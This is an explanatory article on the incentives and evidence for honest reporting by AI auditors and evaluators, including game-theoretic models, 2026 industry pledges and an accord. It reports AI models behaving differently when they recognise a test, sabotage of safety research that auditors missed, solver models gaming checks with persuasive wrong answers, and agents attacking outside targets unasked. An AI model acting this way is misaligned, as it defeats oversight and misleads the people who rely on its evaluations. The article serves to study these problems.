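# Do monitors and auditors of AI systems report honestly? Incentives and evidence

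## Who reports on AI developers' systems, and what makes a report honest?

A monitor of an AI system is a person, an organisation or another AI model that watches the system, or the company behind it, and reports on it to someone else. Most monitoring focuses on a small group of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own models. Consultancies, non-profit groups and government institutes also test them, sometimes with the help of other AI models. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public rely on the reports, mostly because they cannot repeat the tests themselves.

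Firms have long hired outsiders to inspect their accounts and factories, and much of the evidence on when inspectors report honestly comes from those inspections. Outside evaluation of AI developers has a much shorter record, and its rules are still being developed.

### Developer, monitor and principal

A monitor reports to what economists call the principal, which for an AI developer may be the public, a regulator or the company's own board. The developer knows the most about the system, the monitor sees part of what the developer sees, and the principal knows the least. The principal uses the monitor's report to decide whether to buy, insure or permit the system.

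*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the principal cannot simply look for itself, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately secret and a lay reader could not interpret them anyway. Most outside assessments therefore rest on public information, which seldom shows under what conditions a test ran or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Even a sound conclusion can become misleading within weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits. But Anthropic, which would have to submit to the audits, gives similar reasons for not publishing everything, arguing that some details would help malicious actors and that others are trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs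 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Even when a developer publishes longer reports, it still decides what to leave out. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks already run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out that line as the most telling in the essay.

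Giving the job to an outside monitor does not remove this difficulty. A principal who cannot check the developer usually cannot check the monitor either, because the principal still lacks access to the confidential material that the monitor used and the skills to judge it.

### The kinds of monitor

The developer's internal safety team is closest to the system. Anthropic, for instance, has its own risk assessment teams and published a risk report in August 2026. Such teams can see nearly everything, but they answer to the managers whose product they are examining.

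An auditor checks a developer's system or claims against a standard and issues a report that others rely on. The nearest current example of a paid auditor is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Faculty would evaluate its models and "red-team" them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic will fund the work directly, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

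Non-profit evaluators also test AI systems and report the results. SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Such an evaluator acts as an auditor when outsiders rely on its findings to judge the developer.

Governments have set up institutes for the same purpose, and some of them test jointly. The institutes of Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced what each participant did. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models. A monitor's name can therefore appear on the cover of a report even if it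 had little control over the test.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works in the developer's offices. Six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026). They have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

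Finally, the monitor may be an AI model. In an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write two audits of every research record before human auditors examined it (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, 2026).

These kinds of monitor overlap. Anthropic is to pay Faculty to work inside the company, and a government institute may use an AI model to read transcripts. Who pays a monitor, who gives it access and who can dismiss it matter more for its honesty than which kind it is.

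### From an observation to a published report

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* gives an example from September 2025 of how a finding about a model is reported. Four monitors examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before its release: the company's own staff, the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluator Apollo Research, and an automated auditor, which is an AI system that converses with the model under test.

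When the automated auditor pressed the model to agree with its political views, the model replied that it thought this was a test. It gave such replies, or refused for the same reason, about 13% of the time, far more often than earlier models did.

Anthropic's researchers then had to judge what that meant. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during tests, which would make its good scores weaker evidence. When the researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to accompany the model's suspicion that it was being tested, misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. They concluded that they could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained its low rate of deception. Anthropic published that conclusion in the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

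In this case, a finding that weakened the company's own favourable scores reached the public, which counts in favour of internal monitors. It cannot show what else the staff saw and left out, and a report can go wrong at any stage between the staff's observations and publication.

At the observation stage, monitors usually fail through honest error, looking in good faith but missing the problem. Tests of AI models are especially prone to this because a model may behave differently depending on who seems to be testing it. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks and varied only who the user appeared to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,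 added that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, and newer ones no longer do. An evaluator could accurately report such a model's good behaviour and still be wrong about how it treats other users.

Most findings need interpretation, and a monitor with some reason to hope for a good result may read doubtful evidence leniently without noticing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and come to see the staff almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Anthropic's scheme was five days old at the time, so their remarks are only informed warnings about what embedding would do.

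Every sentence in a report can be true even though the monitor left out a finding that would have changed the reader's mind. The monitor may do this without being told to. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even without explicit censorship. A monitor may also decide before any test what to leave unexamined. If the monitor does include a finding in the write-up, the developer can still remove it at publication. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The contracts that Anthropic and its evaluators worked out in the autumn deal largely with the publication stage. A reader who doesn't see the finding won't know whether the monitor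 or the developer removed it.

Falsification is the most obvious failure of honesty. A monitor falsifies a report when it writes something it knows is untrue or describes a test it never ran. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a falsified report would have stated that the model showed no sign of recognising that it was being tested. A monitor can falsify at any stage, since it can invent an observation as easily as a verdict.

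### Honest and accurate are different things

An honest report matches the monitor's evidence, including the unfavourable parts, and discloses what the monitor did not examine. It can still be wrong about the system if the monitor's test was too weak. A dishonest report may also happen to be accurate, for example when an evaluator skips the test and presents a correct guess as a result.

Honest error damages only a report's accuracy, while omission and falsification are failures of honesty under any definition. Unconscious leniency is harder to classify because the lenient monitor believes everything it writes. There is still good reason to treat it as a matter of honesty, because the monitor had the evidence and its own interest or attachment biased its interpretation. Someone with the same evidence and no stake would have written a different report. Calling a report dishonest in this sense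 does not accuse the person who wrote it. The difference between leniency and lying matters for remedies, since the threat of a penalty may deter a liar but have no effect on someone who doesn't know they are being lenient.

The same test applies to monitors that are not individual people. If a tester at an organisation truthfully records a fault and a manager deletes it, the organisation's report is dishonest even though the tester was honest. One can check an AI model's report against the material the model received, without settling whether the model believes anything.

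The worst outcome for the principal is a false clean report, one that says a system meets the standard when the monitor has evidence that it does not. An outside reader cannot tell such a report from an honest mistake, because the auditor may write "We found no serious problem" whether he overlooked the problem, persuaded himself it was not serious, left it out or lied. Even honest, skilled auditors miss serious problems. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors who were trying to find deliberate sabotage in AI safety research failed to identify most of it.

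A fault discovered after a clean report does not prove that the auditor was dishonest. Even a long run of such cases is ambiguous, because an auditor who overlooks a fault and one who hides it both report that there is none. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence beyond the report, such as the auditor's working notes, a second independent check of the same items, or a comparison with auditors who had different incentives. The public has rarely had any of this evidence for AI systems.

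### Watching the developer and watching the monitor

Calls for "more monitoring" of AI sometimes mean closer scrutiny of the developer. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks on whatever changes fastest. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, but they think the top two levels are not yet achievable.

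Even that highest level would protect the principal only against a deceitful developer. To scrutinize the monitor, they propose an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

An evaluator who sees more of a developer's systems should make fewer honest errors, but leaving out a finding becomes riskier only if someone checks the evaluator's work. A developer can greatly expand evaluators' access without adding such checks. Embedding evaluators expands only their access unless the developer also arranges for their work to be checked.

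### The pledges and the accord of September 2026

A fairly small group of specialists had been studying these questions. The questions became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when developers began making large promises that depended on outside monitors.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI was speeding up the construction of its own successors and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. Competitors have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they cannot verify it. Amodei therefore proposed, as a first step, that every leading company give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains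 its models. He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the step at once, whatever other companies did. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that such evaluators were a good idea and that his company would adopt them too.

This gives the monitor more responsibility than testing a finished model does. If companies slow down because evaluators vouch for their rivals, a report that wrongly clears one company misleads all the others.

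The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and behaviour of its models during training and use;
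- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and by November Amodei was proposing legislation that would cover auditing and embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

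The gaps in the accord matter more for the honesty of monitors than its four layers do. Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company is to find its own external auditor, and the only body the accord places above that auditor is a committee of the same company's board.

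## When does it pay an auditor to report falsely?

An auditor that has found a serious fault in a developer's system can report it or issue a false clean report. The developer usually prefers the clean report and can reward it, most simply by hiring the auditor again. The auditor weighs that reward against the chance of being caught, the loss that would follow, and its own reluctance to lie.

### The honesty condition

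A single inequality can hold all of these considerations. The auditor reports honestly if

qL + c ≥ ΔV + B

where

- *q* is the chance that someone exposes a false clean report;
- *L* is what the auditor then loses, through fines, damages, a withdrawn licence or departing clients;
- *c* is the auditor's own cost of lying, such as guilt or the work of doctoring records;
- *V* is the value of future work from the client;
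- *Δ* is the rise in the chance of keeping that work after a clean report;
- *B* is any side benefit, such as a bribe or a job offer.

The inequality is a simplification made for this text, but the ideas behind it are old. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a violation against the probability and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies his reasoning to AI models that check one another.

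Suppose that a developer's future business is worth $3m to an auditing firm, and that a clean report raises the chance of keeping it from 40% to 90%, so Δ is 0.5. Suppose also that the firm has no scruples about lying (c = 0), that nobody offers it a side payment (B = 0), and that exposure would cost it $5m. A false clean report then brings an expected $1.5m, so the firm will lie unless the chance of exposure is at least 30%. If a regulator assigned the auditor and the developer could not replace it, Δ would be zero, and any positive chance of exposure would be enough to deter the firm from lying. Trials of randomly assigned auditors have tested this prediction.

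The threshold is sensitive to the other terms. Scruples worth $0.5m to the firm lower it from 30% to 20%, while a side benefit of $1m raises it to 50%. If the client's business is worth $12m instead of $3m, the firm gains $6m by lying and loses at most $5m, so even certain exposure would not deter it. An auditor that depends on one large client can easily be in this position. Raising the fine may not deter a small firm or non-profit, because it cannot pay more than it has.

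Honest auditors are sometimes blamed too when a system they passed turns out to be dangerous, so the risk of punishment deters lying only to the extent that lying increases it. If an honest auditor has a 10% risk of punishment and a dishonest one has a 30% risk, lying adds only 20 percentage points. In the example, the dishonest auditor's risk would have to reach 40% before honesty paid. A regulator that punishes every auditor whose client has an accident therefore does little to deter false reports, despite its severity, and may drive careful auditors out of the business.

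The values of q and c differ between kinds of dishonesty. An auditor who invents a test must also invent records, which an investigator can ask to see. Leaving out a finding is safer, since the auditor can say that it seemed minor. The inequality doesn't apply to unconscious leniency, because the auditor never considers whether to lie.

Raising q may also lower c. There is evidence that people's own reluctance to lie can weaken when others check them more closely, so raising q may reduce false reporting less than it would if c stayed fixed.

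For a non-profit evaluator that earns no fees, V may be continued access to a developer's models. An individual employee may care more about a future job at the developer than about the organisation's income, so the condition can hold for the organisation but fail for the person who writes the report.

An AI model used as a monitor has no clients or career. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when its training signal makes that behaviour more likely, which doesn't assume that the model thinks about rewards. Under this definition, L is the training penalty for passing a faulty answer, and B is whatever reward training happens to give for a lenient verdict.

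### What it costs to outbid the developer

The developer can raise the side benefit B, which we have treated as fixed so far. How much it will offer depends on how much a bad report would cost it. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) set out the standard theory of such deals.

In Tirole's model, a principal employs an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch the agent. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the principal does not. An agent with an easy job can claim that it was hard, so the principal has to leave the agent some extra pay. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof that the job was easy, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. The principal could use that proof to withhold the extra pay, so the agent would pay the supervisor up to that full amount to hide it. To get the proof, the principal has to offer the supervisor at least as much for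 presenting it as the agent would pay for hiding it.

Suppose the agent is a developer and the supervisor is an auditor. The auditor finds a dangerous capability in a model, and reporting it would delay the release and cost the developer $40m. If the auditor earns the same fee whatever it reports, any bribe under $40m leaves both of them better off. Rewarding the auditor with $30m for the evidence would not prevent the bribe, because the developer could offer $35m and still save $5m. The reward would have to be at least $40m, because the developer would then gain nothing by outbidding it.

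Few principals could pay that. If one audit in ten produced such a finding, the average cost would be $4m per audit. In theory the principal could recover the money by charging auditors in advance for the job, as Becker and George Stigler proposed for law enforcers in 1974. But a small evaluator would struggle to raise $4m before it had tested anything.

Making the bribe less efficient is cheaper. Developers seldom pay auditors in cash. They may instead offer consulting contracts, shares or jobs, which can be worth less to the auditor than they cost the developer. If the auditor gains only 50 cents from every dollar the developer spends, a reward of $20m is enough. Rules against doing other business with the client, or taking a job there soon after an audit, lower the required reward even if determined people can get around them.

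The principal can also reduce what is at stake. If an adverse finding led to a $10m repair instead of a $40m delay, a $10m reward would be enough, but the developer would then have less reason to avoid the fault. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont later concluded that, for regulated companies in general, the danger of a captured supervisor is a reason to keep the company's stake in the report small. The pledges of September 2026 raise the stakes, because the price of a favourable report rises if a whole industry sets its pace by what evaluators report.

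A company can spend less on keeping its auditor honest if it occasionally sends a second one. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), by Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, studies a company with a cheap internal auditor who may collude with the manager and an expensive external auditor who does not collude. Because of the expense, the company sends the external auditor only some of the time, at random.

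Suppose that a backcheck of this kind follows one audit in five, always uncovers a suppressed finding, and leads to penalties totaling $100m for the developer and the auditor. Suppressing the finding saves the developer $40m in four cases out of five, or $32m on average, but brings an expected penalty of $20m. Together the two gain $12m on average, so a reward of $12m is enough to stop the deal. If the backcheck follows 29% of audits, the deal loses money even without a reward. These figures assume that the second auditor is honest. If the developer can bribe that auditor too, the principal pays for a second audit that reveals nothing new.

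An auditor paid a flat fee from public money may have little reason to look for violations. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, 1995) models an inspector who monitors a polluting factory. Nobody can observe how hard he works, and he may take a bribe instead of reporting what he finds. The hope of a bribe gives him a reason to look, so a government that eliminates bribery and pays a flat salary may end up with an honest inspector who does very little inspecting. Mookherjee and Png conclude that the government should eliminate bribery and pay the inspector for the violations he reports. They also warn that a modest increase in the penalty for corruption can simply make bribes larger, because the inspector wants compensation for the added risk.

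The pooled or government funding that Anthropic favours in the long term would weaken the link between a favourable report and future income (the ΔV term), but it would not by itself give an evaluator a reason to search hard.

Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang's *Making Corruption Harder* (2018) adds the idea of varying the monitor's reward at random and keeping the amount secret from the person under investigation. Suppose the developer in the $40m case can make only one offer. If everyone knows that the auditor's reward is $20m, the developer offers slightly more, the auditor always accepts, and the developer comes out nearly $20m ahead. If the principal instead draws the reward at random between nothing and $40m and tells only the auditor, the developer's best offer is still $20m, but the auditor refuses it half of the time. The average reward on offer is the same, but half of the findings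 are now reported and the developer's expected gain falls to $10m. The reward has to stay secret, which is hard to guarantee when an evaluator works in the developer's office.

Rewards for evidence suit cases in which the evidence needs no interpretation. An AI evaluator may have a transcript of a model doing something dangerous, but must often judge whether the model would do the same outside the test. An evaluator who could receive millions for an adverse finding has a motive to exaggerate. Tirole's model excludes this problem by assuming that the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. An AI regulator would have to deal with it by demanding results that others can reproduce.

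### Why successful checking undermines itself

An auditor may have reason to be idle, like Mookherjee and Png's inspector, even when nobody offers a bribe. Checking costs money, and if the auditor earns its living by finding faults, checking pays only while there are faults to find. Suppose an auditor checks a developer constantly. The developer behaves well, so the auditor finds nothing and starts checking less to save money. The developer notices and cuts corners, and after a while checking becomes worthwhile again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Neither "always check" nor "never check" is a stable choice, because the developer's response to each gives the auditor a reason to switch.

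Agarwal and colleagues find the same structure in pairs of AI models. The solver answers a question, and the auditor decides whether to send the answer to a more thorough review. The solver can gain from a persuasive wrong answer, because ordinary training on human ratings tends to reward plausible answers over admissions of ignorance. Let G be that gain, and let P be the reward the solver loses when a review catches the wrong answer. The solver does better by answering properly only if the chance of a review, multiplied by P, exceeds G.

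The auditor earns R for catching a bad answer, pays K for every review, and pays a further F when it raises a false alarm. A review is worthwhile as long as bad answers are common enough. Setting each model's gain from changing its behaviour to zero gives the point where the two balance:

- share of answers that the auditor sends to review = G / P
- share of answers that are good = (R − K) / (R + F)

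With invented values of G = 1 and P = 5, the auditor reviews 20% of answers, and with R = 10, K = 2 and F = 2, two thirds of answers are good. At the balance point, doubling the solver's penalty, P, to 10 cuts reviews to 10% of answers without reducing misconduct, since the share of good answers is still two thirds. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch, R, to 20 does reduce misconduct, increasing the share of good answers to 82%.

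This result describes a balance point, and Agarwal and colleagues note that two models in training will not in general settle there. The models may circle around it, as the auditor and developer did above. Agarwal and colleagues propose continually changing the rewards during training to keep the models close to the most desirable state, in which the solver answers well and the auditor seldom has to step in.

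They tried this on programming problems with two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor either wrote one test that it expected the program to fail or let the program pass. After each round of training, a controller chose the next set of rewards from a list of eight, favouring sets that had worked well on problems not used in training. It based these choices on a scale that gave 1 for a correct program that passed without a false alarm, 0.5 for an error that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining to answer, and −1 for an error that the auditor missed.

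Under the changing rewards, the share of all problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% under two schemes with fixed rewards, and at 62% when the solver trained without an auditor. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the share was 57% under the changing rewards and 84% under a fixed scheme that rewarded only correctness. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often, and it solved fewer of the 400 tasks than it did under the fixed scheme.

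Agarwal and colleagues ran each scheme only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Programming tasks also have an objective test of who is right, which most safety evaluations lack. More importantly for the inspection problem, the main experiments compare ways of setting rewards but do not vary the solver's penalty alone to see whether the auditor checks less. The claim that harsher penalties weaken checking therefore rests on the mathematics.

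The mathematics is still a useful warning for anyone who uses one AI model to approve another's actions. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the safety of such a system depends partly on whether the monitor still has an incentive to check once the monitored model begins to look reliable. The same would be true of a human evaluator who has cleared a developer's last five models. An evaluator who skips the sixth set of tests and writes the usual report is describing work they did not do, even though they are not hiding a known fault.

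### Bounties and payments that the government can take back

A government could try to solve the inspection problem by paying auditors for every unsafe company they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares such "bounty incentives" with "vigilant incentives", under which every auditor receives a payment but must return it if the government finds that the auditor missed wrongdoing. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) uses the same game but calls the bounties "adversarial incentives".

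The game has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. The companies race in pairs to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves one and a half times as fast in the main example, but it risks a disaster and would lose the prize if one happened. Auditors choose their quality before the companies choose how to behave. A high-quality auditor pays for better tools and staff and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a low-quality auditor catches none. The auditor slows any company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

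Each company sees the quality of its auditor and follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is high-quality.

Incentives for auditors matter most in what Bova et al. call the dilemma zone, where the risk of disaster is high enough that society would prefer companies to be safe, but too low for companies to choose safety on their own. With the speed advantage used in the main example, this zone covers disaster risks between about 33% and 78% in the model. Society does better if companies take the risk when it is below this range, and companies are careful even without monitoring when it is above.

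High quality costs an auditor 1 unit more than it earns from clients, and low quality breaks even. The bounty or payment is 1.2 units. Putting these values into the payoff table of Bova and colleagues gives the auditor's net result in each case:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Returnable payment, high-quality auditor | Returnable payment, low-quality auditor |
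|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under bounties, the low-quality auditor does better in every row. A bounty above about 1.7 units would change the middle row, because it would make looking for companies that are always unsafe profitable. A larger bounty would not change the bottom row, because companies that adapt to their auditor behave well whenever they get a high-quality one, so that auditor never catches anyone and never collects. With the returnable payment, the high-quality auditor does better in the bottom row. It keeps its money because its clients behave well, while the low-quality auditor must return the money because its clients do not.

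Bova et al. then let auditors and companies learn. Both mostly copy peers who do better than they do, and very occasionally try a random strategy. Under bounties, no auditor invests in quality in the long run, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. Under returnable payments, many auditors in that zone invest and unsafe behaviour becomes less common, but the inspection problem remains. If companies drift into being safe regardless of their auditor, the top row of the table applies, and a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 while a high-quality one earns 0.2. Auditors then stop investing, and unsafe companies return.

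Combining bounties with returnable payments works badly. When Bova et al. paid out a fifth of the money as bounties, the benefit of the returnable payments collapsed, though paying out a tenth did little harm. They add that auditors paid for each fault they find might invent or exaggerate faults, and that a reputation system could act as a hidden bounty if it gave its best ratings to whoever reported the most violations. They do not extend this objection to ordinary bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its own software and is not punished when they find them.

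This differs from Tirole, whose principal pays for evidence, because the two models address different failures. Tirole's supervisor receives evidence without effort and might sell it to the agent, so the principal has to offer more for the evidence than the agent would. In the game of Bova et al., an auditor has to invest before it can see anything, and a good auditor reports whatever it sees. A steady payment keeps that auditor looking even when there may be nothing to find. Neither model shows what a principal should do when the auditor can both shirk and sell evidence.

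The case for returnable payments rests on several assumptions that may not hold for real AI companies. One is that companies can judge an auditor's quality in advance and still have time to change course. A developer that has finished training a model before the auditor arrives can no longer change much of what it did, so an auditor offered a bounty might find something.

The scheme also depends on the government finding out whenever an auditor has missed an unsafe company. If it finds out only a quarter of the time, a low-quality auditor keeps three quarters of its payments, and the payment has to exceed 4 units instead of 1 before high-quality auditing is more profitable. This is the term qL again, where L is the payment and q is the chance that the government's own monitoring exposes the auditor. Bova et al. accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently.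 A government that could do so reliably might have less need for auditors. Bova et al. respond that a government regulator with the same detection rate would reduce unsafe behaviour further, but would also keep slowing companies down where the risks were low. Private auditors stop checking in those cases because it is unprofitable.

The payments are also less effective when there are ten companies instead of 50, and the companies behave more erratically. Cutting the number of auditors to ten changes nothing. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so the ten-company case is closer to the market that regulators face.

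The largest omission from Bova et al.'s game is bribery. They discuss the danger that companies will reward auditors for approving their systems, and say that a big enough prize could outweigh anything the government offers. In the game, the prize in the companies' race is worth 100 units per period and the auditor's payment is 1.2. If both are in the same currency, a company could pay the auditor many times that amount and still spend only a small share of the prize. The returnable payment is large enough to motivate effort in this game, but by Tirole's reasoning it would be far too small to keep the auditor honest.

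Bova et al. also tried fining auditors who fail to prevent a disaster. A high enough fine removed low-quality auditors except where the risks were lowest. But they warn that nobody would enter the market if good auditors also ran a substantial risk of being fined, a problem similar to that of honest auditors being blamed.

### Adding users, journalists and language models

Users can discipline monitors too, if they know which ones do their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users to the game and lets "regulators", who may be private audit firms, decide whether to enforce the rules. Without a reward, a regulator always does better by not enforcing, however severe the punishment for developers. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can start the familiar cycle in which regulators enforce the rules, developers behave safely, regulators stop enforcing,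 and developers become unsafe again. The cycle breaks if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, because the regulator's income then depends on enforcing the rules. With an income of 4, this works when enforcement costs 0.5 and fails when it costs 5. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists, who can investigate either developers or regulators, as a way for users to learn of that reputation. If the journalists always report accurately on developers, users can rely on them and developers behave safely without much formal regulation. But when users follow their advice, investigating is worthwhile for journalists only if it costs less than the chance of being wrong without it, multiplied by the reputation at stake. This is close to the honesty condition for auditors. Where reputations matter little, accurate reporting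 collapses and unsafe development increases.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the version of the game with users, developers and regulators. The models were on the whole less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts, and they behaved differently from each other. In single-round games, making trust depend on the regulator's reputation encouraged safe development among the GPT-4o players, while the Mistral players showed little trust. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have been responding to both the payoffs and its training data about real users, companies and regulators. If so, its choices are weak evidence about the incentives in the game, and weaker still about how a real audit firm would respond to them.

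## Does checking people more often make them more honest?

Closer checking raises q, the chance of exposure, but it may also lower c, the auditor's reluctance to lie. Since the early 2000s, economists and psychologists have looked for this second effect in students, bus passengers, online workers and exam graders, with mixed results. The better evidence is of people becoming less honest about things nobody is checking.

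### Deterrence and crowding out

Gary Becker's account of crime predicts that people cheat less when detection becomes more likely. According to Ryvkin et al. (2017), researchers generally agree that monitoring and enforcement can reduce corruption.

The rival prediction is crowding out, in which introducing or tightening a check weakens a person's own motive to be honest. Schulze and Frank (2003), in *Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation*, suggest that a check shows people that their principal no longer trusts them. They repeat an anecdote from the economist Bruno Frey about Swiss universities. When officials began to monitor teaching, professors who had taught more than the required eight hours a week stopped teaching the extra hours.

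Another economist, David Kreps, has a more ordinary explanation for such cases, in which the professors never had a special motive that they could lose. Employees who don't know how much work is enough do extra to be safe, and once they are given an explicit minimum, they know where they can stop.

Under the honesty condition, tighter checking makes an auditor more honest only if the rise in q (the chance of exposure), multiplied by L (the loss if exposed), is larger than the fall in c (the value of its scruples). Suppose the auditing firm that gains $1.5m from a false clean report, and would lose $5m if exposed, has scruples worth $0.5m. With a 22% chance of exposure, its expected loss is $1.1m. Its scruples bring the total to $1.6m, which is more than the gain, so it reports honestly. Now suppose a regulator raises the chance to 28%, and the firm resents this so much that it loses its scruples.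 The expected loss is now $1.4m, which is less than the gain, so the firm lies. It becomes honest again only when the chance reaches 30%, where the expected loss alone matches the gain.

Someone with no scruples has none to lose, so more checking can only deter them. Crowding out should do the most damage among honest people who face a light check or a small penalty. It should also be easiest to see in matters that nobody checks, because q does not rise there to offset the fall in c.

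Few of the people in these experiments resemble auditors. Most were workers, passengers or officials who were being checked, as developers are in an audit. They did not report on anyone else and had no client to keep, so the ΔV term was missing. The experiments also usually had a clear right answer, such as which side a coin had landed on, while safety evaluations seldom do. They can show how fear of exposure interacts with a person's own honesty, but they are a poor guide to how a firm would treat a client worth half its income.

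### Where more checking reduced cheating

The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Independent engineers estimated what each road had cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the officials' accounts. Raising the share of projects that the government audited from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

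The engineers took the measurements, so the result does not depend on the government auditors' own reports. Olken also tried getting more villagers to take part in the monitoring. This had little effect on average and helped only where villagers had less reason to leave the work to one another and where local elites had less control over the process.

Few regulators could afford to go from 4% to 100%, and the comparison cannot show what a rise to 20% would have done. Missing money is also only one kind of corruption, and an official who can no longer overcharge for gravel may still give jobs to his friends.

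A smaller increase in inspections had much less effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and three co-authors describe an experiment in which the environmental regulator doubled the rate of inspection for one group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more. The researchers attribute this to the random assignment. When the regulator chose its own targets, it inspected plants it suspected and found more extreme polluters than the random visits did. If a body that oversees AI evaluators has a small staff, it might likewise do better to re-test the reports it has reason to doubt, although evaluators could then learn what arouses suspicion.

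Both field experiments checked the party that was supposed to follow the rules, which in AI would be the developer. Neither tested whether checking auditors more often makes them more honest.

Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, varied the chance of an audit and its consequences. The online experiment had 815 participants, all of whom had seen the less profitable result of what was essentially a coin toss. In the basic version, reporting it truthfully earned $0.50 and lying earned $1.00. Participants knew the chance that an audit would reveal the real result. Depending on the group, audits led to a $1 fine for cheaters, a reward for honest participants, or both.

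| Chance of an audit | What an audit led to | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24% |
| 1% | $1 fine for cheating | 15% |
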